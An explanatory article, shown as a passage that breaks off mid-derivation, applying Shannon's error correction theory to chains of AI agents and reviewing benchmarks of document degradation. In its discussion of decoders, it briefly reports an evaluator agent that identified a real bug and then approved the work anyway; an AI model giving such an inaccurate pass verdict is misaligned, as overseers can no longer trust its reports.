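# Can error correction theory bound degradation in chained agent workflows?

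## What would it mean to bound the degradation of a chain of agents?

Error correction theory is the branch of mathematics and engineering that studies how to get a message intact through an unreliable medium, such as a telephone line or radio link. Engineers use it to work out how much extra material to send with a message so that the receiver can repair the damage. A language model is a program that produces text in response to text, and it becomes an agent when software lets it act on files and tools. In a chained agent workflow, each agent works on the artifact the previous one produced, which might be a document, a set of accounts or a program.

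When an agent makes a mistake at step 3, the mistake becomes part of the input to step 4. Error correction theory might let us calculate, from how often an agent errs, how much of the artifact will survive 20 or 200 steps and how much protection would keep the loss below a given level. A bound states that the loss is at most, or at least, a certain amount for every chain that meets certain conditions, and most of the difficulty lies in those conditions.

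Companies already build software with such chains. In 2026, Anthropic described one that produces web applications. A planner agent expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification, a generator agent writes the code, and an evaluator agent clicks through the application looking for bugs. The agents communicate through files. The engineer who designed the chain kept the planner from specifying fine technical details, out of concern that a mistake in the specification would cause errors in all the later work.

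### A ledger and twenty steps

An accounting ledger is easier to reason about than a web application. A chain of agents could edit a ledger with 100 entries, each with a date, payee, category and amount. The first agent splits it into one file per expense category, and the second merges the files back into date order. The third converts the amounts from dollars to euros, and the fourth converts them back. The fifth rewrites the ledger in another accounting program's format, and the sixth restores the original format. The cycle repeats until the chain has run for 20 steps.

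The example adapts one from *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), which tested models on similar tasks with real documents, including the ledger of a non-profit called Hack Club. Every edit had a reverse, so a perfect model would return the original, and comparing the last file with the first gave a score for the chain. The three strongest models tested lost about a quarter of the content, on average, over 20 steps.

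Fidelity and all-steps success can give very different scores for the same ledger. Fidelity measures what share of the content that should have survived actually did. Suppose the agent at step 7 writes $1,520 where the ledger had $1,250, and every later agent handles the wrong figure correctly. At the end, 99 of the 100 entries match the original, so fidelity is 99% if we count by entries. It would be higher if we counted by characters, so a fidelity figure means little unless the unit is stated. All-steps success is the probability that every step in the chain is correct, and this run counts as a failure because step 7 was wrong. If every run contains one such error, all-steps success is zero even though fidelity is 99%.

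Chains with the same average fidelity can also fail in different ways. One chain might return a perfect ledger in nine runs out of ten and an empty file in the tenth, while another garbles ten entries in every run. Both average 90% fidelity, but all-steps success is 90% for the first and zero for the second. An accountant would surely prefer the first, since an empty file is hard to miss. A later agent can also repair an error. If the agent at step 12 notices the $1,520 and corrects it, fidelity returns to 100%, although the run still fails the all-steps test. Error correction is meant to produce this outcome, in which some steps go wrong but the errors do not reach the end.

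### Shannon's setting

The theory begins with Claude Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which divides communication into five parts. A source produces a message. A transmitter, now usually called the encoder, turns the message into a signal. The channel carries the signal and may damage it. A receiver, or decoder, reconstructs the message, and the destination is the person or machine the message is meant for. The parts need not be far apart. David MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* counts a disk drive as a channel, because the file one reads back may differ from the file one wrote.

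The encoder adds redundancy, meaning content that one could work out from other content. The total at the foot of the ledger is redundant because anyone can add up the column, and if the sum disagrees with the total, something has changed. Ordinary English also has plenty of redundancy. Shannon pointed out that a reader can use context to reconstruct a text even when a sizable fraction of its letters are wrong.

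Mathematically, a channel is a rule that gives the probability of each output for each input. Introductory courses mostly use two simple channels. In the binary symmetric channel, each bit (a 0 or a 1) flips with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the receiver cannot tell which bits flipped. In the erasure channel, each bit either arrives correctly or is replaced by a mark that means "lost". On the ledger, the $1,520 is a flip, or silent error, and an entry that reads "could not convert this amount" is an erasure. An entry that disappears without a mark is neither, and information theorists find channels that drop symbols this way much harder to analyze. Numbering the entries from 1 to 100 would turn such a disappearance into an erasure, because the gap in the numbers would show which entry was lost.

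The same number of errors destroys more information when nobody knows where they are. In Shannon's example, a line carries 1,000 bits per second and gets 1% of them wrong. It transmits information at 919 bits per second, rather than 990, because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong. If the output had nothing to do with the input, half the bits would still match by chance, but the line would transmit no information. Fidelity scores can mislead in the same way. If the ledger had a column marked "paid" or "unpaid", with equal numbers of each, an agent that filled it in by coin toss would score around 50%.

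Capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry data with as few errors as one likes. For the binary symmetric channel it is 1 − *h*(*p*) bits per bit sent, where

*h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

measures the receiver's remaining uncertainty about each bit. For the erasure channel it is just 1 minus the probability of an erasure. With a 5% chance of damage per bit, the erasure channel has a capacity of 0.95 and the flipping channel only about 0.71.

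Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, build a theory of agent networks on the easier channel, the erasure channel. Their erasures are agents that abstain, checks that time out and messages that arrive unusable. They argue that such failures dominate where proof checkers and test runners do the checking, and they exclude confidently wrong messages from the theory. That is a reasonable place to start, but it means the theory does not cover errors like the $1,520.

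### Three copies and a vote

The simplest code repeats everything. Send each bit three times and let the decoder take the majority. The decoder fails only if at least two of the three copies flip. Exactly two flip with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), all three with probability *p*³, and the sum is

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For *p* = 0.05 this gives 0.0075 − 0.00025 = 0.00725, so an error rate of 5% falls to about 0.7%.

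Now apply the sum to the ledger, and suppose that one pass down the chain spoils each entry with probability 5%, independently. A single copy ends with five wrong entries on average, and the chance that all 100 are right is about 0.6%. Run three copies separately, take the majority entry by entry, and the average falls below one wrong entry, with a 48% chance of a perfect ledger. Fidelity has moved from 95% to a little over 99%, which sounds modest, while the chance of a clean result has gone up about eightyfold. (Amounts can be wrong in many ways, so two bad copies will often disagree with each other and leave no majority. At least that failure is visible.)

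This takes three times the work for the same ledger, and the multiple climbs quickly as the required error rate falls. MacKay's example is a disk drive that flips 10% of its bits. Getting the error rate down to the 10⁻¹⁵ a buyer would expect takes about 60 copies. Before Shannon, almost everyone assumed that near-perfect reliability required a transmission rate near zero.

Shannon proved that at any rate below capacity, some code makes the frequency of errors as small as we like. Such a code encodes long blocks of bits together instead of one bit at a time. His proof assigns messages to signals at random and calculates the average error over all such assignments. When the blocks are long and the rate is below capacity, noise rarely makes one message look like another, so the average is tiny. At least one assignment must do as well as the average, so a good code exists.

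### Limits, guarantees and fitted curves

The second half of the theorem is that no code works above capacity. Whatever the engineer does, the excess remains at the receiver as uncertainty. Information theorists call a limit that no design can beat a converse. The first half of the theorem is an achievability result, which shows that some design reaches a given level of performance.

An example in the textbook by Polyanskiy and Wu shows how closely the upper and lower bounds on the best possible performance can agree. They take a channel that flips each bit with probability 11%, allow 1,000 uses of it, and require the whole message to arrive correctly at least 99.9% of the time. Without coding, about 89% of the bits arrive correctly, but the chance that all 1,000 do is practically nil. This gap corresponds to the one between fidelity and all-steps success. Repetition needs 21 copies of each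 bit, so it delivers only 47 bits of message. A Reed-Muller code delivers 112 bits in 1,024 uses. The capacity formula gives an estimate of about 500 bits, which is too high for a block this short, and the actual maximum is between 414 and 416.

The 416 is a converse. The 414 is an achievability result, but its proof does not supply a code that anyone could run. Engineers took about 60 years after Shannon's theorem to build practical codes that performed near the limit.

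Most quantitative statements about agents are instead regularities found by measurement. He and Narayan (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, treat a model that summarizes text for another model as a noisy channel. They estimate the mutual information between the original and the summary, which is the number of bits one reveals about the other, and find that it strongly predicts the second model's performance. This helps anyone choosing a summarizer, but the finding comes from five datasets and three families of models, and no theorem guarantees that it will hold on another dataset.

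For the ledger, a converse might be "No chain built from these agents can return more than 95 correct entries on average." An achievability result, given the error rate and independence assumed above, might be "Three copies and a vote will return at least 99 on average." A fitted curve might be "Chains like this one have tended to lose an entry every four steps." People easily mistake a fitted curve for a converse, and treat the record of one design as a limit on all designs.

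### From the telephone line to the ledger

Shannon's theorem covers only systems that fit its setting, so applying it to agents requires showing how an agent chain would fit. *Eichhorst's Principle*, a short blog post about a conference talk by Ingo Eichhorst, applies the theorem directly. It treats a language model as a noisy channel, compilers and tests as error correction, and the tokens used in the loop as redundancy. On this view, more tokens will not help if a specification exceeds the model's capacity. The intuition may well be sound, but Shannon's capacity is a number calculated from the probabilities of each output for each input, and the post does not give one.

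| Shannon's setting | The ledger chain |
|---|---|
| Source | Whoever supplies the original ledger |
| Encoder | Anything that adds redundancy before the first step: a total, entry numbers, spare copies |
| Channel | One agent's step, with a file and an instruction going in and a new file coming out |
| Decoder | Whatever uses the redundancy to find and repair errors: a script, another model, an accountant |
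| Destination | Whoever relies on the finished ledger |

Many real chains have nothing in the encoder and decoder rows. Even a chain with something in every row has to satisfy five assumptions, none of which is safe to take for granted.

The channel should stay the same from one use to the next. *A Communication-Theoretic Framework for LLM Agents* (Omidvar and Akhlaghi, 2026) makes the comparison precise by holding the model's weights and standing instructions constant and treating each complete answer as one use of the channel. Under those conditions, the model defines a probability for every output given every input. But in the ledger chain the instruction changes at every step, and splitting a file by category is probably riskier than converting its format. One could give each step its own channel, if someone can measure it.

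Errors should be independent. Omidvar and Akhlaghi note that their channel is memoryless (the errors of one use do not depend on those of earlier uses) only across separate calls, and that conversations in which the model builds on earlier turns break this condition. Copies can also fail together. A model still makes errors with random sampling switched off, and three identical requests then tend to produce the same mistake. Voting on those answers leaves the failure rate at 5% instead of reducing it to 0.7%.

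In Shannon's model, the encoder and decoder both know the rules and follow them without error. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) contrasts this with communication between people, whose private ways of encoding and decoding can diverge. Something similar could happen on the ledger if one agent shortens "office supplies" to "OS" and the next files the entry under operating systems. The decoder may also be a model that makes mistakes. In early runs of Anthropic's application builder, the evaluator would identify a real problem and then approve the work anyway.

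The original message should be known, and it should be complete and correct before any noise reaches it. The ledger has such a message. But Anthropic's builder started from a one-sentence request for a game-making program, which named four features, and the planner expanded it into a specification with 16. There was no original to check the added features against, such as music and shareable links. Testing can show whether the finished program works, but it is hard to say what share of the message survived.

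Finally, error correction theory assumes that the message should arrive unchanged. Shannon treated meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem, and *Bridging the Semantic Gap in 6G* (2026) lists as one tacit assumption of his model that the only aim is to avoid symbol errors. This fits a copying step, where the agent only has to pass content on. It doesn't fit a transforming step such as converting dollars to euros, where an agent that reproduces the dollar figures perfectly has failed. The assumption still holds for the ledger example as a whole, because the reverse steps should make the last file match the first, but most office work has no reverse step.

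Even a correct transformation can destroy information. If an agent converts dollars to euros at 0.85 euros to the dollar, $10.03 and $10.04 both round to €8.53, and no later agent can recover the original amount from the euro file. Shannon used the term "distortion" for a change that always happens in the same way, and observed that it can be undone if no two inputs lead to the same output. This conversion fails that condition because of the rounding. To bound degradation across steps like this, one must first decide which losses belong to the task and which to the agent.

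## How much do artifacts degrade when models rewrite them repeatedly?

The ledger example came from DELEGATE-52, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) that Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in April 2026. It is probably the most direct measurement so far of how much content a chain of edits destroys. The benchmark has 310 work environments in 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, genealogy, cooking and music notation. Each environment has a real document found online, five to ten editing tasks, and related documents that the tasks don't require. The main document is 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, usually words or parts of words.

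### Measuring loss without an answer key

Checking an edit normally requires a correct version to compare it with, and writing thousands of those by hand would be expensive. DELEGATE-52 avoids this with its reversible edits. An edit and its reverse, such as splitting the ledger by category and merging it again, make one round trip. A chain has ten round trips, or 20 steps, and edits repeat in shuffled order if the environment has fewer than ten. Each step is a fresh session in which the model is given only the current files and one instruction.

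Some edits would lose information even if done perfectly. For example, rearranging a report's sections would erase their original order. For such edits, the instructions require the model to save the missing information in a separate file for the reverse edit. A perfect model could therefore score 100%, so any shortfall comes from the model.

For each domain, the researchers wrote a parser that breaks a document into its meaningful parts, which a second program compares with those of the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, while writing it as 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect the score. A count of matching characters would penalize the switch to kilograms more than the change in quantity.

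The method scores only complete round trips, so it can't show whether the forward or the reverse edit caused the damage. A model could also score well by leaving the file unchanged, since there would be nothing to reverse. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 individual steps, and it judged that the models had attempted all or part of the edit in 94% of them. In about one step in six, however, the model made only part of the edit. A partial edit is easier to undo than a complete one, so the scores may slightly overstate how well the models did.

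The team ran 19 models from six developers. These are the average scores, out of 100, for five of them:

| Model | 2 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps | 14 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 91.4 | 86.6 | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 76.3 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 85.4 | 79.4 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 83.0 | 73.3 | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 55.9 | 48.3 |

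The average loss across all 19 models was about half the document. Early scores were a poor guide to later ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were less than a point apart after two steps (one round trip), but almost 16 points apart after 20 steps.

Results also vary widely between domains, which the averages don't show. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it scores at least 98% after 20 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 19 models, met that threshold in 11 of 52 domains, while 17 of the 19 met it in Python. Models generally did better on repetitive, tightly structured files than on ordinary prose. This is probably because developers can automatically check whether a program works and train models on the result, but have no comparable check for a recipe or a short story.

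### Losses come in lumps

Average scores fall smoothly, but scores in individual runs do not. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a round trip that loses at least ten points, and such failures account for more than 80% of the total loss in every model. GPT 5.4 had at least one in 55% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 38%. Many round trips without a critical failure returned an almost perfect document. Stronger models scored higher because their critical failures came later and less often, but they were no better at avoiding small errors.

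The clustering of losses counts against treating a step as a channel that damages each entry independently. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3.2 points on average in its first round trip. If a 100-entry ledger lost each entry independently with probability 3.2%, about one round trip in 700 would spoil ten or more entries. In the experiment, 6.5% of Gemini's runs lost at least ten points in the first round trip. Some of this clustering occurs because the benchmark mixes easy and hard documents. But one bad decision, such as putting a whole category in the wrong file, can also spoil many entries together.

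The drops in an average GPT 5.4 run added up to 32.7 points, but the final loss was 28.5, so later steps recovered about four points. Presumably these steps sometimes fixed an inconsistency or restored the right value by luck.

Longer documents degrade more than a simple channel model would suggest. In five domains, the researchers cut one long document down to several sizes and ran GPT 5.4 on each. After 20 steps, the model had kept 91% of the 1,000-token versions but only 60% of the 10,000-token ones. If the chance of error per entry were fixed, a longer document would contain more errors but the same share of correct entries. Instead, the share was about a third lower in the 10,000-token versions, so the chance of error per entry must have risen with length. The effect of length also grew along the chain, with each additional 1,000 tokens lowering the share kept by 0.7 points after two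 steps and 3.6 points after 20.

The irrelevant documents in the model's input had a similar delayed effect. Removing them made little difference to most scores after one round trip, but after ten it raised the scores of the four models tested by about 3 to 8 points, so a short test would have understated the harm.

The decline continued in longer chains. Over 100 steps, GPT 5.4 fell to 59% and GPT 4.1 to 33%. The losses slowed, with roughly two to three times as much damage between steps 10 and 50 as between steps 50 and 100, but none of the four models tested levelled off.

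### Wrong values that look right

With the weakest models in the study, such as GPT 4o, missing content made up more than 70% of the loss. With Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, it made up only about a quarter, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong. Missing content is easier to detect, since an accountant who receives a ledger with 60 entries instead of 100 will probably notice. The better models lost less, but a larger share of their loss was silent errors, which take more redundancy to correct in error correction theory.

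These errors are also hard for another model to detect. Laban and colleagues tested whether a general measure of similarity could replace their 52 parsers. The best candidate was GPT 5.4, prompted to rate how similar two documents were in meaning. On pairs of similar length, its ratings explained less than 25% of the variation in the parser scores. They explained about 40% on the full sample, but that included empty and truncated files, which any method can recognize. Model judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they looked much like the originals. A chain that relies on a general-purpose model to compare each new version with the last would have the same weakness.

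Repeated translation shows how such errors change meaning. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) translated short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One was a news item about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, the item described a bus being fined. After 50, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation, and there had been an explosion. After 100, the compensation was going to a small car. Each version reads as grammatical news. The figure of 50,000 remained throughout but was attached to the wrong facts, and someone who saw only the last version would have no reason to suspect it.

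The study used 150 passages each from news articles, book texts and film scripts. A judge model split each new version into separate factual statements and checked how many the original supported. The rate of loss depended heavily on the language. With Llama 3.1, a small open model, the factual accuracy of the news items fell more than four times as fast when they were translated through Thai as through French. German and Dutch did about as well as French, while Chinese and Vietnamese fell in between. Alternating between two models did not help much. It did slightly worse than either model alone through French, and landed between them through Thai. Stricter instructions and less random sampling reduced the distortion but did not stop it.

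These models had seven to nine billion parameters, dated from 2023 and 2024, and were far weaker than anything a company would now choose for the job, so the speed of the decline is weak evidence of how fast current systems degrade artifacts. The dependence on language is more likely to carry over. It resembles the gap between Python and recipes in DELEGATE-52. In both cases, the same model is a good channel for one kind of content and a poor one for another.

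### Rewriting the file or patching it

In the main DELEGATE-52 experiment, the models had no tools. To change one line, a model had to write out the whole document again, and it could damage any other line in the process. Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models with a basic harness (the software through which a model uses tools) that could read files, write files and run code. The final scores were about six points lower on average with the harness, even though software can replace a single line and leave the rest untouched. GPT 5.4 dropped from 71.5 to 68.3 and GPT 4.1 from 49.5 to 40.4.

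This may be partly because working through tools fills the model's input with extra text. The models made 8 to 12 tool calls per task and read two to five times as much text as they did without tools. They also tended not to make their edits by running code, which would have protected the document. GPT 4.1 did so only 10% of the time, and GPT 5.4 did so 45% of the time. Otherwise they mostly wrote the files out directly, as they had without tools.

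Several developers objected that the experiment tested a poor harness. Commercial coding agents usually have a command that replaces a short string in place, which this harness lacked. An agent that reads a file and writes the whole file back still regenerates all the text. The objection seems right, so the six-point figure should not be applied to a well-built coding agent. But replacing strings helps most when an edit is local. Splitting a ledger into categories moves nearly every entry, and the text still has to pass through the model unless the agent writes a program to move it or has a cut-and-paste command. Laban and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that a short program could complete.

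The researchers' later clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of how well content survives when nobody checks the work between steps. The benchmark did not measure whether users got what they wanted or how commercial products perform. Strong models lost about 19% to 34% over 20 steps, and losses in Python averaged under 1%. According to Microsoft, production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and domain-specific tools. That is plausible, but the clarification gives no measurements of such a system. In terms of error correction theory, DELEGATE-52 measures an uncoded channel, to which engineers can add error correction.

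*PatchWrite* (2026) repairs AI-drafted manuscripts one line at a time and keeps a patch only if the document still compiles. When a language model proposed patches for 192 repair jobs, about 85% of the accepted patches fixed the fault on a strict check. The test used one model and very short articles. Patching protects the lines that nobody asked to change, but the repaired line can still be wrong. Regeneration mixes these two kinds of damage together.

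### Code and memories that grow

A program under development has no original to return to, because every step is supposed to add something. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages in total. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add other programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic fixes. At each stage, the agent sees the new specification and the code it wrote before, but has no record of the earlier conversation and never sees the tests. An agent that builds the first version around the quirks of Python has to rework it when other languages are added.

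None of the 15 models completed a single problem with every stage correct. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of stages. Those tests include the ones from earlier stages, so a mistake at stage 2 can fail every stage after it. On only the tests that were new at each stage, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1%, and on the tests of core features alone it passed 66.8%. These are three measurements of the same programs, and the gap between them is the difference between all-steps success and something closer to fidelity. (Later stages may also be harder in themselves, so a falling pass rate doesn't prove that the earlier code was to blame.)

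The code also became harder to work on, in ways that tests do not detect. Orlanski and colleagues found that the share of a program's complexity in functions with many branches rose in 77% of the runs, and the share of duplicated or needlessly long-winded lines rose in 75.5%. In one run, the main function that Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, as the agent kept adding nearly identical branches. Complexity also became more concentrated in 53% of 473 public Python projects written by humans, but at about a fifth of the agents' pace per step. This comparison is rough because a step was one sampled change in a human project but a whole feature for an agent.

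Agents wrote cleaner code at first when their instructions listed bad habits to avoid or required a plan before coding, but the code then mostly deteriorated at the same rate as without those instructions. The same paper cites EvoClaw, a benchmark by Deng and colleagues that chains agents' code across 98 milestones, where pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

Agents that work for weeks also depend on an artifact they maintain for themselves, namely their notes. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, put ten memory systems through 50 simulated sessions, about 122,000 tokens in all, and asked questions along the way that a program could mark. Some of the systems stored every conversation word for word and searched it when needed. Others had the model rewrite a compact memory as the history grew. This table gives the share of facts missing from memory by the last session:

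| Memory system | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text with search | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Notes the model manages itself | 76% | 9% | 17% | 1% |
| Running summary | 88% | 56% | 22% | 60% |
| Repeated consolidation | 88% | 97% | 30% | 88% |

A newer model does not always lose less. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost almost nothing from notes it managed itself, but it was much worse than its predecessor at maintaining a summary. When a different model replaced Haiku 4.5 at session 30 in one system, the memory lost an additional 64% of its stored facts. Zhu and colleagues found that a memory with a tight word limit lost facts under every model they tried. This is expected, because a fixed number of words cannot hold an ever-growing number of facts.

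The raw-text system never lost a fact, but its accuracy on stored facts fell by 29 to 37 percentage points as similar entries piled up. When a fact had changed, it gave an outdated value more than half the time. It rarely abstained, and it increasingly gave values that belonged to someone else. Users therefore got silent errors at read time even though the stored text was intact.

### Results from newer models

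There appears to be no published DELEGATE-52 score for any model released after the original 19. The 25% figure describes the best models of spring 2026 and is probably out of date. The tested version of GPT 4o scored 14.7, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5. Today's strongest models very likely keep more than 81% of a document over 20 steps, but how much more is unknown.

Related tests from autumn 2026 suggest that the problem persists. *WordEval* (2026) tested eight agent systems on editing Word documents and inspected the properties of the resulting files. Many systems still struggled with single edits, and even the strongest did worse when a task combined several. The documents were synthetic, so the scores do not predict how often an office worker would have problems.

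*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied successive agents, each leaving the next a short account of what it had learned. The researchers built the simulated worlds, so they knew what each account should have contained. All six models lost something at the handoff. A chain of eight agents got about as far as a single agent did after roughly four "lives". The loss occurred when an agent turned its experience into a note, not when an existing document was rewritten, so careful copying later could not restore it.

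### Copying and transforming

Most steps in these chains involve both copying and transforming. When an agent converts the ledger to euros, it must change the amounts but keep the dates and payees the same. The experiments suggest that models have trouble with both copying and transforming, so better arithmetic alone would probably not prevent the degradation.

Laban and colleagues ran GPT 5.2 through 14,973 separate round trips and found lower scores when the edit required splitting and merging files or sorting items into classes, where the model has to keep track of the whole document. Scores were higher for local changes to strings of text. The type of edit explained little on its own (every correlation was below 0.1), but scores fell when edits combined several kinds of operation, from an average of 94.0% with one kind to 82.6% with five.

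In another experiment, content loss was greater when the edits varied than when the same edit was repeated. GPT 5.4 kept 87% of the content when a chain repeated one edit and its reverse ten times, compared with 67% when the chain cycled through different edits. The two scores were almost the same after the first round trip. Apparently the first pass leaves the document in a form that the same edit can handle without much further harm, while a different edit causes new damage. A loss rate measured on one repeated task could therefore greatly underestimate the loss in a mixed workflow.

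Models also change material they should copy. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested models on bugs whose smallest possible fix was known. GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, produced a working program on the first attempt 82% of the time, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as extensive as those of Claude Opus 4.7. Unnecessary changes to code can be harmless if the program still passes its tests, but similar changes to a contract or ledger could alter something that no test covers.

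*Staying on Task* (2026) found that models with room for hundreds of pages of input can fail at long item-by-item conversions, a task close to copying, well within that nominal capacity. Confusing input formats, difficult individual items and long inputs caused the failures. The paper recommends numbering the items, saving the output in chunks and dividing the work into smaller pieces.

Software can do most copying without loss, as the raw-text memories did. A chain that moves files with ordinary commands and sends a model only the passages that need to change avoids much of the degradation without an error-correcting code. The model still has to make those changes, and it can make mistakes that don't come from lost information. When Zhu and colleagues asked their agents what a value had been before its latest change, or how many times it had changed, the agents often failed to work out the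 answer even with the complete history.

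## Does a constant error rate per step predict the loss?

The simplest forecast for a chain assumes that the same fraction of the content survives every step. If that fraction is *r*, the share left after *n* steps is

*r*ⁿ.

The geometric model assumes that an agent loses the same fraction of what remains at every step. An agent that keeps 99% of a ledger at each step would leave 82% after 20 steps, 37% after 100 and almost nothing after 1,000. The model is appealing because it needs only one number. If it were right, a company could measure the loss from a single step and work out how many steps a chain can run before it loses too much.

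The formula also gives all-steps success if *r* is the chance that a step is correct, and in this case it provides provable bounds. Suppose the hazard rate (the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far) never drops below *e*. Then all-steps success after *n* steps is at most (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If the hazard rate never rises above *e*, all-steps success is at least (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Using either bound requires knowing that the hazard rate stays on the relevant side of *e* for the whole chain. Measuring *e* over the first few steps and extrapolating fits a curve but does not establish a bound.

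### The argument that long outputs are doomed

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the formula famous in 2023 with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it. LeCun let *e* be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 tokens at an error rate of 1%. Better training can reduce *e*, but on this argument a long enough output still fails. PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reported that he repeated the claim at New York University in September 2025.

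The argument depends on two assumptions, which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state openly when they use the same formula. Errors must be independent and equally likely at every step, and the model must never recover from one. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

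Equal risk is doubtful even within a single answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) divides tokens into a few key ones, which hold the answer together, and a large remainder that rarely goes wrong. With *k* key tokens, the chance of a correct answer becomes

(1 − *e*ₖₑᵧ)ᵏ × (1 − *e*ₙₒₙ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

A 1,000-token answer is almost never right if every token has a 1% error rate. If only 20 key tokens have that rate and the rest fail once in 100,000, the answer is right 81% of the time. The chance of a correct answer still falls geometrically with the number of key tokens, so this helps with long outputs only if key tokens become rarer as the output grows.

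The other assumption, that errors are never corrected, drew an early objection. In the comments on *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that a model reasoning step by step can write down a wrong answer, notice it and correct it, so the chance of ending up wrong can fall as the text gets longer. Theorists still sometimes rule out such correction. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that extending two sequences never brings them closer together, so later tokens cannot undo an earlier error. That assumption is fairly natural for a model that can only append text, but much less so for agents that rewrite a file, because a later agent can overwrite the $1,520 with $1,250 and leave no trace of the mistake.

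Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but disputes that it describes the systems people run. A model paired with a checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, can go back and retry a bad step. Miranda proposes comparing the geometric curve with a model that allows recovery from errors, but the post reports no data.

### Testing the forecast on DELEGATE-52

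Laban and colleagues' scores for documents edited over 20 steps allow a direct test of a constant error rate. Each round trip is two steps, so the geometric forecast for the final score is the score after the first round trip raised to the tenth power. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Score after 1 round trip | Forecast after 5 | Score after 5 | Forecast after 10 | Score after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
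| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 85 | 86.6 | 72 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 74 | 79.5 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 75 | 79.4 | 56 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 63 | 73.3 | 39 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 64 | 62.1 | 41 | 48.3 |

All 19 models finished above their forecasts, mostly by a wide margin. The forecast becomes less accurate as the chain gets longer. Over 100 steps, it predicts a score of about 5% for GPT 5.4, which scored 58.7%, and 0.3% for GPT 4.1, which scored 33.3%.

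This comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the geometric model because the edits repeat, up to ten times each in the 100-step chains, and repeated edits do less damage than new ones. When Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 repeat a single edit, it kept 87%, against a forecast of 54%.

The first five round trips are a cleaner test because no edit repeats in them. In those trips, 18 of the 19 models still scored above the forecast, GPT 5.4 by about five points, while GPT 5 scored two points below it. Repetition therefore accounts for some of the slowdown but not all of it.

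The same experiment also allows a test closer to all-steps success. In 13.9% of GPT 5.4's runs, the first round trip was a critical failure, meaning a loss of at least ten points. If that rate stayed constant, 22% of runs would complete ten round trips without a critical failure, but about 45% did. Among runs with no earlier critical failure, the chance of one fell from about 14% in the first round trip to about 4% in the tenth.

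### Two reasons for losses to slow down

A pooled average can slow down even when the geometric model is exactly right for every document in it. Suppose half the documents in a collection lose nothing and the other half lose 10% of what remains in each round. The average loss in the first round is 5%, and a forecast based on it gives 60% after ten rounds. The true average is

½ + ½ × 0.9¹⁰ = 67%.

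After 50 rounds, a constant error rate predicts an average of 8%, but the true average is 50%. The fragile documents degrade mostly in the early rounds, and after that the average mainly reflects documents that were never at risk.

This happens with any mixture. If each document has its own constant survival rate, the average of the *n*th powers is at least the *n*th power of the average, by Jensen's inequality. Under that assumption, the forecast from the first round is a guaranteed minimum for the pooled score. GPT 5's shortfall suggests that the assumption does not always hold. It lost 8.5% of the content in the first round trip and about 11.5% of the remainder in each of the next two. A mixture of constant rates cannot produce a rising loss rate, although a rise based on two later rounds could be noise.

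Losses can also slow because later steps repair earlier ones. Treat each entry in the ledger as either good or bad. At every step a good entry goes bad with probability *a*, and a bad entry becomes good again with probability *b*. If *g*ₙ is the share of good entries after *n* steps, then

*g*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *a*)*g*ₙ + *b*(1 − *g*ₙ).

Starting from a perfect ledger, this gives

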